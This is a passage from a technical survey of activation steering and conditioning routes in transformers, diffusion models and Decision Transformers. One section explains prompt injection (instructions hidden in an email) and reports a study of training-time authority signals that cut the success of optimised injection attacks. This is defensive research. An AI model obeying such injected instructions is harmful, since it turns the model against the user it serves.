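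Rotary position encoding, used in Llama and many other models, also prevents an exact cancellation. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Before division by $\sqrt d$, the resulting score is $q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the tokens (*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, 2025). A constant key shift therefore contributes $\alpha\,q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,\delta_k$, which varies with $j$. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the same kind of term for a learned key bias.

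For example, if one pair of entries rotates by 0.5 radians per position and the query and key shifts are both $(1,0)$, their contribution is the cosine of the angle between them after rotation, which is 1 for the token itself, 0.54 for the token two places back and $-0.99$ for the token six places back. The steering vector therefore shifts this head's attention toward tokens at certain distances. Other pairs rotate much more slowly, and for those the shift nearly cancels over short stretches of text. Values do not rotate, so their shift still passes through in full. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their derivation and write that minor modifications would cover it. For keys, that is true if software adds the shift after the rotation, but a vector added to the residual stream enters before the rotation.

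### Normalisation

RMSNorm, the variant of layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean, divides an activation of $n$ entries by the square root of their mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)=\frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_k z_k^2}}\odot\gamma$$

With $\gamma$ set to 1, the activation $(3,4)$ normalises to about $(0.85,\,1.13)$. Adding $(2,0)$ gives $(5,4)$, which normalises to about $(1.10,\,0.88)$. Adding $(5,0)$ instead gives about $(1.26,\,0.63)$ after normalisation. The second entry is still 4 in the residual stream, but the block receives a smaller value for it as the added vector grows. With larger coefficients, the normalised result approaches $(1.41,\,0)$, so the block receives almost nothing except the steering direction. This helps explain why very strong steering produces text that ignores the question.

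Normalisation also makes the attention derivation approximate. Activation vectors differ in length across positions, so after each is divided by its length, the same added vector causes a larger shift at some positions than at others, and the shifts in the keys no longer cancel exactly. In Cheng and colleagues' version of the derivation with RMSNorm, a head's output still consists of the original values and a constant from the steering vector, but each is multiplied by a factor that varies with position.

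### Angle and length

A fixed coefficient steers tokens with shorter activations more strongly. Suppose the added vector $\alpha v$ has length 5 and is perpendicular to the activation. The cosine of the angle between the result and $v$ is 0.45 if the activation has length 10, and 0.24 if it has length 20.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the angle and length of activations separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given activations scaled to length one did almost as well as those given the original activations, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. Almost all the information about these concepts is therefore in the direction of the activations.

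They then steered by setting the angle directly. Let $r$ be the activation's length, $s$ the steering direction scaled to length one, and $u$ the direction of the part of the activation perpendicular to $s$. The new activation is

$$h'=b\,r\left(\tau s+\sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;u\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the desired cosine and $b$ multiplies the length. For $(3,4)$ and $s=(1,0)$, the length is 5 and the cosine is 0.6. Rotating to a cosine of 0.8 with $b=1$ gives $(4,3)$. Reaching the same cosine by addition gives $(5.33,\,4)$, which has length 6.67. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods, which differ in whether they keep the length and whether they bring every token to the same cosine:

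| Method | Keeps the length? | Same cosine for every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed vector | No | No |
| Adding a fixed vector, then restoring the length | Yes | No |
| Adding with a coefficient computed for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotating to a target cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotating by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotating to a target cosine and multiplying the length | No, unless $b=1$ | Yes |

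They applied each method at every token, three quarters of the way through the network. At a target cosine of 0.7, the highest tested, rotation caused a large rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a larger loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions than addition with a coefficient for each token. This contradicts the argument, made by advocates of rotation, that keeping an activation's length protects the quality of the text. Addition changes the length. If an activation starts perpendicular to $s$, adding enough of $s$ to reach a cosine of 0.7 makes the activation 40% longer. Multiplying the length by 1.2 after rotation cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested. They tried no factor above 1.2, so the best value may be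 higher.

Factors other than length also affected the results. Adding a fixed vector gave similar results whether or not the activation's original length was then restored. But adding the vector and restoring the length gave different results from rotating the activation by a fixed angle, even though both methods keep the length and use a fixed strength. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to how each method spreads the change in angle over the tokens.

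One proposed explanation is that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold, so strong steering at a fixed length leaves less room for other information. Another possible explanation comes from the architecture. The next block normalises its input, so the values it works with are the same for any $b$. But it adds its output to the unnormalised activation, and the longer that activation is, the less the output changes its direction. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only one layer per model and one method of finding the steering direction.

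### Scale, shift and gate

*Feature-wise linear modulation* (FiLM) combines multiplication with addition:

$$h'=\gamma(c)\odot h+\beta(c)$$

The network computes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ from an outside input $c$. *Temporal FiLM* (Birnbaum, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) describes this method as an extension of batch normalisation, an older method whose scale and shift are constant after training. In one early use, $c$ came from a picture, and a single network could redraw a photograph in the artistic style of whichever picture it received. In another, $c$ came from a question about an image.

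Adaptive layer norm applies the same idea at a transformer's normalisation steps. Gottlob, Thimonier and colleagues (2026), in *One-Way Coupling via Patchwise Adaptive Normalization in Transformer Surrogates*, give the version from the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator. With $g$ for the gate, it is

$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma(c))\odot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)+\beta(c),\qquad h\leftarrow h+g(c)\odot\mathrm{Block}(\tilde h)$$

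Three learned linear maps produce $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $g$ from the conditioning vector. The gate $g$ multiplies the block's output before it joins the residual stream. In the adaLN-Zero variant, all gates start at zero, so each block initially passes its input on unchanged, which keeps early training stable.

The shift $\beta(c)$ resembles a steering vector but is added after normalisation, so it does not shrink the other entries. It also goes only into that block instead of staying in the residual stream. Torop and colleagues applied this kind of shift to a model that was never trained for it by adding a fixed vector to an attention block's input. Their method beat the other existing steering methods in 10 of their 16 tests.

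Multiplication can do several things that addition cannot. Suppose an entry is 3 at one token and $-2$ at another. A scale of 0 removes it from both, but adding $-3$ gives 0 and $-5$. A scale of 2 widens the gap between the tokens from 5 to 10, whereas adding a constant to both never changes the gap. (In the residual stream, normalisation makes an added vector shrink other entries too, but it shrinks them all by the same factor.)

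Scaling can also change how a head compares tokens. If $H$ is the matrix that combines a head's query and key matrices and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scales, the score between two normalised activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ changes from $x_i^{\top}Hx_j$ to

$$(Dx_i)^{\top}H\,(Dx_j)=x_i^{\top}(DHD)\,x_j$$

Unlike a prefix, a scale vector has the same effect as changing $H$, but it can only rescale the rows and columns of $H$. In the simplest case, equal scales multiply every attention score by the same positive number. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that this makes attention sharper or flatter, while adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%, and doubling the scores gives 88% and 12%.

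A conditioning vector can switch off a whole block by setting the block's gate to zero. An added vector could do that only by cancelling the block's output, which differs for each token.

The scale leaves an entry of zero at zero, which is one reason to pair it with a shift. It also acts on each entry separately, while the direction for a concept usually involves many entries. For a trained model, *clamping* can get around this by removing the activation's component along the steering direction and then adding $\alpha v$, so that each token ends up with the same component along that direction. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried clamping with trained vectors in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* and found no essential difference from plain addition.

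In standard adaptive layer norm, every token gets the same scale, shift and gate. This suits a signal that applies to the whole input, such as a class label. Gottlob and colleagues simulate physical systems where conditions differ across the grid, such as rock blocking the flow in some places, so they compute a separate scale, shift and gate for each patch. If the conditioning signal stays fixed, the network can compute these values once and reuse them at every step.

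### One layer or all layers

Since the residual stream carries an added vector to every later layer, adding it once can be enough. Adding it at every layer from 16 to 31 puts sixteen copies in the stream, so each needs a smaller coefficient. According to Torop and colleagues, most work on steering whole layers either picks the single layer where the concept is easiest to detect or steers every layer, using a separate vector for each.

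The layer where a vector is added determines how much later computation can respond to it. Ignoring the final normalisation, a vector added after the last layer would change each vocabulary token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the context. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a similar effect with a vector trained for the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector acted directly on the unembedding and through the MLP, largely bypassing attention. Bao and colleagues chose middle layers, such as layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, because steering vectors usually work best there.

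A vector's effect also depends on where within a layer it is applied. Torop and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express more desire for power, which a judge model scored from 1 to 4. The unsteered model scored 1.83. Steering the output of whole layers raised the score to 2.49 and steering the input of attention blocks raised it to 2.91, but steering only the input of MLP blocks left it almost unchanged at 1.80.

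### Prompt tokens or every token

With prompt-only steering, the software stops adding the vector after prefill. The vector then affects the answer only through the steered tokens' cached keys and values, except that steering the last prompt token also directly affects the first answer token.

Bao and colleagues trained vectors for each kind of steering, fitting the coefficient along with the direction. The vectors had to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, on whether it addressed the request and on fluency, and combined these into an overall score that is low if any one of them is low. The table gives the best overall score for each choice of positions, with the best concept score in brackets, for ten concepts per model:

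| Steered tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and answer tokens | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| Last two prompt tokens | 0.68 (0.82) | 0.71 (0.94) | 1.11 (1.28) |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the whole prompt made the concept most present in the answers but gave the worst overall scores. Steering only four tokens gave the best overall score, and steering four at each end did slightly worse. The prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were a sizable share of a typical prompt.

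Prompt-only steering did much less harm to other abilities than steering at every token. On a small set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 32B solved 97% without steering, 78% with prompt-only vectors and 7% with vectors at every token. Both drops are partly due to the scoring, because some vectors pushed the model to answer in code, which was marked wrong even if it would have computed the right answer. Halving the coefficient of the every-token vectors raised accuracy to 82% but made them easy to override. When the user told the model to avoid the concept, their overall steering score was 0.91 at full strength and 0.15 at half strength, compared with 0.71 for prompt-only vectors.

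The effect of a few steered tokens can fade in a long text, as one would expect if attention is spread across many other cached entries. On mathematics prompts, which ran to about 1,000 tokens because they included worked examples, Gemma 2 2B's concept score was 0.33 with vectors applied only to the prompt and 1.18 with steering at every token. Qwen2.5 32B scored 1.02 with both methods. Bao and colleagues attribute the equal scores to the larger model's abilities, but the two models also come from different families.

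In a case study of one concept and one request in Gemma 2 2B, steering at every token made most heads attend heavily to the marker that opens the text and weakened attention among the words of the request and the answer. Steering only at the prompt's tokens left attention much closer to normal. The disrupted attention is consistent with the loss of mathematical ability, but a single example cannot establish the cause.

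The two kinds of training also found different vectors for the same concept, with cosine similarities below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that a vector made to be applied at every token cannot simply be applied at a few prompt tokens instead. Zhu and Zhu did succeed in applying existing vectors over a short span, but the results do not directly conflict, because that span could extend into the answer and their tasks were different.

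Bao and colleagues also tested Belitsky and colleagues' cache steering on Qwen2.5 32B. It scored 0.18 overall, compared with 0.92 for a trained vector applied at every token. They tried only one setting of cache steering's strengths, and the method involves no training, so the gap may be due more to training than to the choice between editing the cache and editing activations.

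## When a network is trained with a conditioning signal, should it arrive as tokens or by a separate path?

When a network is trained with a conditioning signal, its weights adapt to whichever route the signal takes. Researchers have compared routes by training similar networks for image generation, control of simulated robots and language. A separate path did better when the signal was a single target score or marked which text carries authority, while attention did better when the signal was a whole image. For class labels in image generators, the results conflict. Most of these experiments changed something else along with the route, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the route itself.

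### A class label for a whole image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, the network needs a number called the *timestep*, which indicates how noisy the image still is, and information about what the image should contain. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the Diffusion Transformer and tried four ways to supply these inputs. A label specified the image's content as one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The software compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image to a 32 by 32 grid and cuts the grid into 256 patches, which become the network's tokens.

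| Route | How the timestep and label enter | Compute per forward pass, in Gflops (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | As two more tokens beside the 256 patches | 119.4 |
| Cross-attention | As a separate sequence of two vectors, which an additional attention block in every layer reads | 137.6 |
| adaLN | As one summed vector that sets the scale and shift in every layer | 118.6 |
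| adaLN-Zero | As in adaLN, but the vector also sets gates that start at zero | 118.6 |

Two more tokens lengthen the sequence by less than 1%, so they add little compute. Cross-attention adds the most compute because its extra blocks run on every patch in every layer.

Peebles and Xie scored the images by *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). To compute it, software feeds real and generated images to a trained image classifier and records activations near the classifier's output. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these activations for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

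$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If there were only one activation, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, means of 5 and 4 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give $1+1=2$. FID is lower, which is better, when the images look real and are as varied as real ones. It does not measure whether each image matches its label, so it shows only indirectly how well a network uses the label. It also depends on how the images were sampled, so scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

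The researchers trained one network of each design at their largest model size. The adaLN-Zero network had a lower FID than the extra-token and cross-attention networks throughout training, and after 400,000 steps its FID was nearly half that of the extra-token network. It also clearly outperformed the plain adaLN network, which uses the same compute.

adaLN-Zero differs from plain adaLN only in its gates, which make each layer start as the *identity*, passing its input on unchanged. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that a similar start speeds up large-scale training. The networks with extra tokens and cross-attention had no such gates, so part of adaLN-Zero's lead over them probably comes from how it starts training, not from the route of the label.

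The designs also differ in their number of weights. In each layer, adaLN-Zero uses a linear map from a vector of 1,152 numbers to six vectors of the same width: a scale, a shift and a gate each for the attention block and the MLP block. The maps have about 8 million weights per layer and 223 million over 28 layers, half as many as all the attention and MLP blocks. They need almost no compute because each runs once per forward pass rather than once per patch. Peebles and Xie compared the designs by compute, arguing that weight counts don't reflect factors such as image resolution. The gap might have been smaller if the designs had equal numbers of weights.

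Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Channels Left Behind*, repeated the comparison of adaLN-Zero with two conditioning tokens and found a much smaller gap. They trained a 12-layer SiT, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, for 100,000 steps. FID was 47.2 with tokens and 45.4 with adaLN-Zero, a difference of 4%.

The separate path's advantage grew when training included methods designed to speed up learning. One of these, REPA, pushes the network's internal features towards those of a pretrained vision model. It lowered FID to 33.8 for the network with tokens and to 27.2 for the one with adaLN-Zero. Another method, which spreads out the features of different images, improved adaLN-Zero's FID to 40.4 but slightly worsened the token network's, to 48.4.

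Several things could explain why the gap in plain training was much smaller than in 2022. Park and colleagues trained smaller networks for a quarter as many steps. They also sampled images with *classifier-free guidance*, which Peebles and Xie left out of their comparison. With guidance, the network makes one prediction with the label and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. This may help a network that uses the label only weakly. Park and colleagues also trained with a single random seed, so some of the 4% could be due to chance.

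Park and colleagues also compared how much the gates differed between every pair of ImageNet classes with how far apart the two classes are in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Dog and tiger, for example, are five links apart. More distant classes had more different gates, especially after training with REPA. The researchers then altered the gates in one layer of trained networks, keeping each gate's signs and overall length. A 30% change worsened FID by up to 5.4 points in the network trained with REPA and had much smaller effects in the others. The network trained with REPA therefore relied on the exact pattern of its gates, which fits the finding that REPA helped less without them.

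In another retraining, attention did better at low resolution but failed at a higher one. Berrada, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *On Improved Conditioning Mechanisms and Pre-training Strategies for Diffusion Models*, trained several image generators under the same conditions, including two versions of the largest Diffusion Transformer. At 256 by 256 pixels, the version that received the class label through attention reached a better FID (1.71) than the version that received it through layer norm (1.95). When training continued at 512 by 512 pixels, the attention version diverged (its training broke down), while the layer-norm version reached 2.85. Berrada and colleagues had already found training with cross-attention unstable and had to normalise the queries and keys.

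These networks trained for longer than those of 2022 and on batches eight times as large. Attention may need more training before it improves results, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that. Based on all three studies, adaLN-Zero is the safer choice for a class label because it used little compute and trained stably, but it may not always give the best images.

Berrada and colleagues moved the label into attention because signals that share one conditioning vector can interfere. Image generators often also receive the original size of each training image, so they can learn from small images without producing blurry ones. If the software adds the embeddings of the size, the label and the timestep, one linear map has to separate them. In practice, changing the requested size could change what the image showed.

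To fix this, they sent the label through attention and gave the size signal almost no weight during the early denoising steps, when the contents of the image take shape. To measure the remaining interference, they generated images from the same noise and label with different size settings and scored how different the images looked. Changing the weighting over the denoising steps cut this score from 0.33 to 0.04, with almost no change in FID.

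### Signals with many parts

A class label gives one piece of information about the whole image, but another image or a sentence gives many, each relevant to different parts of the output. In *Conditional Diffusion on Web-Scale Image Pairs Leads to Diverse Image Variations*, Kumar, Houlsby and Hoogeboom (2024) trained a generator to produce one image from a web page, using another image from the same page as the conditioning signal. If the page was about dolphins, for instance, both images would probably show dolphins.

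The researchers used a frozen vision model to turn the conditioning image into vectors, and compared two ways of supplying them to the generator. One used a single vector for the whole image to set the scales and shifts of FiLM layers. The other supplied a separate vector for each patch through cross-attention. Cross-attention did consistently better with both vision models they tried.

The comparison changed the amount of information as well as the route, because the cross-attention version received many vectors and the FiLM version only one. The amount and the route are hard to separate. Cross-attention to a single vector adds the same thing at every position, so it is of little use unless there are several vectors to choose from. FiLM can handle many vectors if each belongs to a known place in the output, as in Gottlob and colleagues' grid simulations. But a dolphin at the left of one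 photograph may be at the right of the next, so no fixed pairing of patches would work, whereas attention can match patches by their content.

Patch vectors can carry almost all the information in an image. When Kumar and colleagues trained their generator to reproduce the conditioning image, it made nearly perfect copies after fewer than 100,000 steps. That is too much information for a generator meant to produce variations, so they trained it on pairs of different images.

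Some generators that work from text use both routes. In FLUX schnell, one text encoder supplies a vector for each token of the prompt, and the image patches read these through attention. A second encoder, CLIP, supplies a single *pooled* vector for the whole prompt, which helps to set the scales and shifts. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, tested how much each route contributes by switching it off in trained models. The table gives the average CLIP score, which measures how well the images match their prompts, for 1,000 short and 1,000 long prompts:

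| Model and prompt length | Both routes | Without the pooled vector | Without the per-token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, 10 tokens | 30.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| FLUX schnell, 77 tokens | 33.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 |
| HiDream-Fast, 10 tokens | 30.3 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| HiDream-Fast, 77 tokens | 32.9 | 32.9 | 16.8 |

The pooled vector made no difference in HiDream-Fast. In FLUX schnell, it mattered for short prompts but hardly at all for long ones. A single vector can hold most of a ten-token prompt, and FLUX schnell's images still matched short prompts fairly well with only the pooled vector. But another score, which predicts human ratings, fell much more without the per-token vectors than without the pooled one, even for short prompts.

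These models were trained with both routes available. The per-token vectors describe the prompt in more detail, so learning to use the pooled vector as well would have added little. Switching off a route after training therefore shows how much the finished model relies on it, but doesn't show how well a model trained with that route alone would do. Some newer generators have no pooled text vector, and Starodubcev and colleagues report that the images from these generators match prompts about as well.

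The pooled vector was more useful as an adjustable control. Let $y(p)$ be the conditioning vector that the network computes from prompt $p$ and the timestep. Starodubcev and colleagues replaced it with

$$\hat y=y(p)+w\,\big(y(p_+)-y(p_-)\big)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are short texts that describe what to move towards and away from, and $w$ sets the strength. With "long hair" and "short hair", the hair in the image grew longer. With "modern car" and "old car", the style of the car changed. This requires no training and almost no extra compute, and the image patches still read the user's full prompt through attention.

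People compared images made with and without this guidance. When it was used to make FLUX schnell's images more attractive, they preferred the guided image for its looks 72% of the time and for its complexity 78% of the time. The guided images won 48% of comparisons on relevance to the prompt and freedom from defects. With very strong guidance, the prompt had too little effect on the image, but leaving the first few layers unguided gave a better balance between attractiveness and faithfulness to the prompt.

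Guidance also worked on COSMOS, a generator built without a pooled text vector. Starodubcev and colleagues trained a small MLP to supply one and left the rest of the network frozen. The new vector alone did not improve the images, which won 49% of comparisons on appearance, but adding guidance raised that to 60%. So a separate path can be useful for later control even when attention already conveys the whole prompt.

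### A target return in a Decision Transformer

A *Decision Transformer* learns to control something, such as a simulated robot, from recordings of earlier attempts. Each time step of a recording becomes three tokens, one for the state, one for the action and one for the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end. After training, the user sets a high target return, and the software subtracts each reward from it. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the next return token is 90. The network predicts actions like those that led to such returns in the recordings.

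Each return token holds a single number but takes up as much of the sequence as a full description of the robot's state. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) that nearly all the return tokens are also redundant. Two successive returns differ by the reward earned between them, so the latest return and the past rewards together contain everything in the earlier return tokens. In the standard theory of such problems, past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the current situation, so the past rewards add nothing.

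The experiment compared three networks on nine tasks with simulated walking and running bodies, where a score of 100 means expert performance. The first was an ordinary Decision Transformer, and the second had all return tokens masked except the latest. In the third, the transformer read only observations and actions, and the latest return set the scale and shift of an adaptive layer norm just before the network predicted the action. The average scores were 75.0 for the ordinary network, 75.3 with masking and 82.6 with adaptive layer norm.

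The masked network and the one with adaptive layer norm both received only the latest return, so comparing them is close to a direct test of the route by which the return arrives. However, they also differed in where the return could act, since a token can influence every layer, while this layer norm acts only at the end. Almost half of the total gain over the ordinary network came from a single task, making a one-legged robot hop, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. All three designs scored the same on the puzzle game 2048.

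Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that return tokens distract attention. In two of the tasks, the ordinary network spread its attention widely over past steps, while the network without return tokens focused on recent ones. Focusing on recent steps suits these tasks, where the latest state is in principle enough to choose an action.

The group's later design, SlimDT, also removes the return tokens, but it can combine the returns with the states either before or after the transformer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, calculate that removing the tokens cuts the sequence to two thirds of its length and the attention computation to four ninths. With 20 time steps, the sequence shrinks from 60 tokens to 40. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons falls from $60^2=3{,}600$ to $40^2=1{,}600$. If the returns enter through cross-attention,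 that adds $20^2=400$ comparisons, bringing the total to 2,000, or five ninths of the original number.

The saving in total compute is smaller. The MLPs and the query, key and value matrices process each token separately, so their compute falls only in proportion to length. In a standard transformer as narrow as this one, with activations of 128 numbers, comparing 60 tokens and averaging their values takes about 7% of the operations. Total compute should therefore fall to about 65%. With much longer sequences, it would approach four ninths, or 44%.

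On the walking and running tasks, SlimDT's best version applied adaptive layer norm after the transformer. This is the earlier design, and both papers report the same scores for it, so SlimDT's result does not independently confirm the earlier one. The new results come from Adroit, a set of harder tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, a hammer or a door. The ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 32.2 and SlimDT averaged 53.1, but SlimDT's figure takes the best of several versions for each task. Its best single version still averaged 48.3.

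Adaptive layer norm failed on Adroit. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to rewards that jump suddenly after small changes in the state. A jump indicates to the controller an important event that may not be obvious from the state. The sequence of past returns contains these jumps, but adaptive layer norm gives each state only the return for the same time step. The group had anticipated this exception to the earlier argument that past returns are redundant. In such tasks, a version that reads the whole sequence of returns has an advantage.

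Ordinary cross-attention failed as well. In its usual form, the states supply the queries while the returns supply the keys and values. The researchers explain that returns contain too little information to fill two of the three roles. Their formula makes the problem concrete. If $R_j$ is the return at step $j$, the new representation of state $i$ is

$$s_i'=\sum_j b_{ij}\,W_V E(R_j)$$

where $E$ is a linear embedding and the weights $b_{ij}$ depend on the state. Each value is a linear function of a single number, and so is any weighted average of the values. Everything that the network knew about the robot's joints and position has to pass through one average return.

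The solution was to take the values from the states and either the keys or the queries from the returns. The output is then a mixture of states, and the returns determine the proportions. The version that took keys from the returns, applied before the transformer, averaged 48.3. A simpler method, which expanded the return to 64 numbers and joined them to the state vector, also did well, with an average of 45.6.

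The failure may not apply to cross-attention in general, because SlimDT's formula replaces the state with the block's output, whereas most transformers add the two.

### Marking which text carries authority

A language model may receive a user's instruction and the text of an email in the same sequence of tokens. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in the email, hoping the model will follow it. One defence is to train the model with a signal that marks which text it should obey. Unlike a class label, this signal has to differ between parts of the input.

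Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, compared three ways to supply it. The first uses *delimiters*, special tokens that mark where instructions and data begin. The second adds a trained vector to the embedding of every token, with a different vector for each level of authority. The third is their own method, AIR, which adds such a vector at every layer:

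$$h_i^{\ell}\leftarrow h_i^{\ell}+s^{\ell}_{k(i)}$$

Here $k(i)$ is the authority level of token $i$ (instruction, data or the model's own response), and each layer has its own trained vectors. Software assigns the levels according to where text comes from, so wording an email as an instruction doesn't raise its level.

AIR needs few extra weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. With three levels and one more addition after the last layer, AIR adds $33\times3\times4{,}096$, or about 0.4 million, weights, an increase of 0.005%.

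With delimiters, a token in the middle of a long email gets information about its status only by attending to the marker. Adding a vector to each embedding avoids this, but Kariyappa and Suh suspected that the vector's influence weakens in later layers. As blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, the vector becomes a smaller part of what each layer receives after normalisation. Their method, AIR, supplies the signal at every layer. They compare it to rotary position encoding, which supplies position information at every layer, whereas older transformers supplied it only at the input.

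With AIR, the model can also learn, separately for each layer, how much attention the data tokens receive as a group. For example, it could attend freely to the data in early layers and limit the data's influence in later ones. Kariyappa and Suh did not test whether AIR works this way.

They trained three base models to follow instructions, and then trained them again on examples with injected instructions that the model should ignore. The second stage used either supervised training on correct answers or preference training, which contrasts a correct answer with one that obeys the injected instruction. All three ways of marking authority blocked nearly every simple, handwritten attack. The researchers then used a much stronger attack, in which a program with access to the model's weights optimises the injected text. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded:

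| Model and training | Delimiters | Vector at the input | Vector at every layer (AIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

AIR did best in every row, by factors ranging from 1.4 to nine. The last two columns show the same kind of signal applied at one layer and at all layers, so they are the best evidence that the number of layers matters. The evidence for vectors over tokens at the input is weaker, because input vectors beat delimiters in the two larger models but did worse in the smallest.

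The size of the added vectors also mattered. Qwen's activations are much larger than Llama's, and AIR protected Qwen poorly until Kariyappa and Suh made its vectors five times larger at the start of training. They made the same change to the input vectors for a fair comparison, but did not have the computing power to search for the best size. Some of the variation between models may therefore come from the choice of vector size.

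AIR usually had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training, where quality dropped by 4.2%. In a separate test of whether models follow commands in the instructions but ignore those in the data, AIR with preference training did best at both. With supervised training, AIR still separated the two better than the other methods, but it made some models less likely to follow commands in the instructions.

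Kariyappa and Suh warn that AIR offers no formal guarantee, so a more advanced attack might still succeed. They tested only single exchanges, and their optimised attack always used the same harmless target phrase. Longer conversations and agents that read many web pages give an attacker more opportunities, and the researchers left both to future work.

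## How is a steering vector found for a model that is already trained?

Steering a trained model requires a direction in activation space, a layer and a coefficient. The layer and coefficient usually come from trying several values. Most methods find the direction by comparing activations on contrasting texts, but the direction can also be learned through training. Either way, the vector can capture something other than the intended concept, often because something else in the data varied with it.

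*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to word embeddings and image generators, where adding a direction could make a face smile. An early version for language models, the Plug and Play Language Model (2019), used a separate classifier to adjust activations while the model wrote. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model reproduce particular sentences almost perfectly. In 2023, several groups obtained directions by comparing activations, which took much less computation.

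### Subtracting activations

Turner and colleagues' method, *ActAdd*, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, runs the model on each, and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. It then multiplies the differences by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt, position by position. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

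A steering vector made from one pair of prompts includes everything that differs between them, not just the intended concept. "Love" and "Hate", for example, also differ in spelling, in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them.

*Contrastive activation addition* reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two options. Both texts in a pair contain the same question $x_i$, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour ($y_i^+$) and the other with the letter of the opposite answer ($y_i^-$). The vector is the difference in means at the answer letter:

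$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

This requires no gradients and took less than five minutes on one GPU. For a two-dimensional example, suppose that two pairs of texts give these activations:

| Pair | Formal text | Informal text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

The average difference is $v=(3,1)$. Subtracting the informal mean, $(1,2)$, from the formal mean, $(4,3)$, gives the same vector, so the pairing does not affect the result. Adding $v$ to the informal mean with a coefficient of 1 gives the formal mean.

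A single activation may need a different coefficient. For example, the dot product of $h=(2,1)$ with $v$ is 7, while the formal mean's is 15. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the dot product by $\alpha\,(v\cdot v)=10\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.8$ brings it to 15 and gives $(4.4,\,1.8)$. In practice, researchers usually pick one coefficient for all tokens by experiment. Panickssery and colleagues kept theirs small because larger ones made free-form answers worse.

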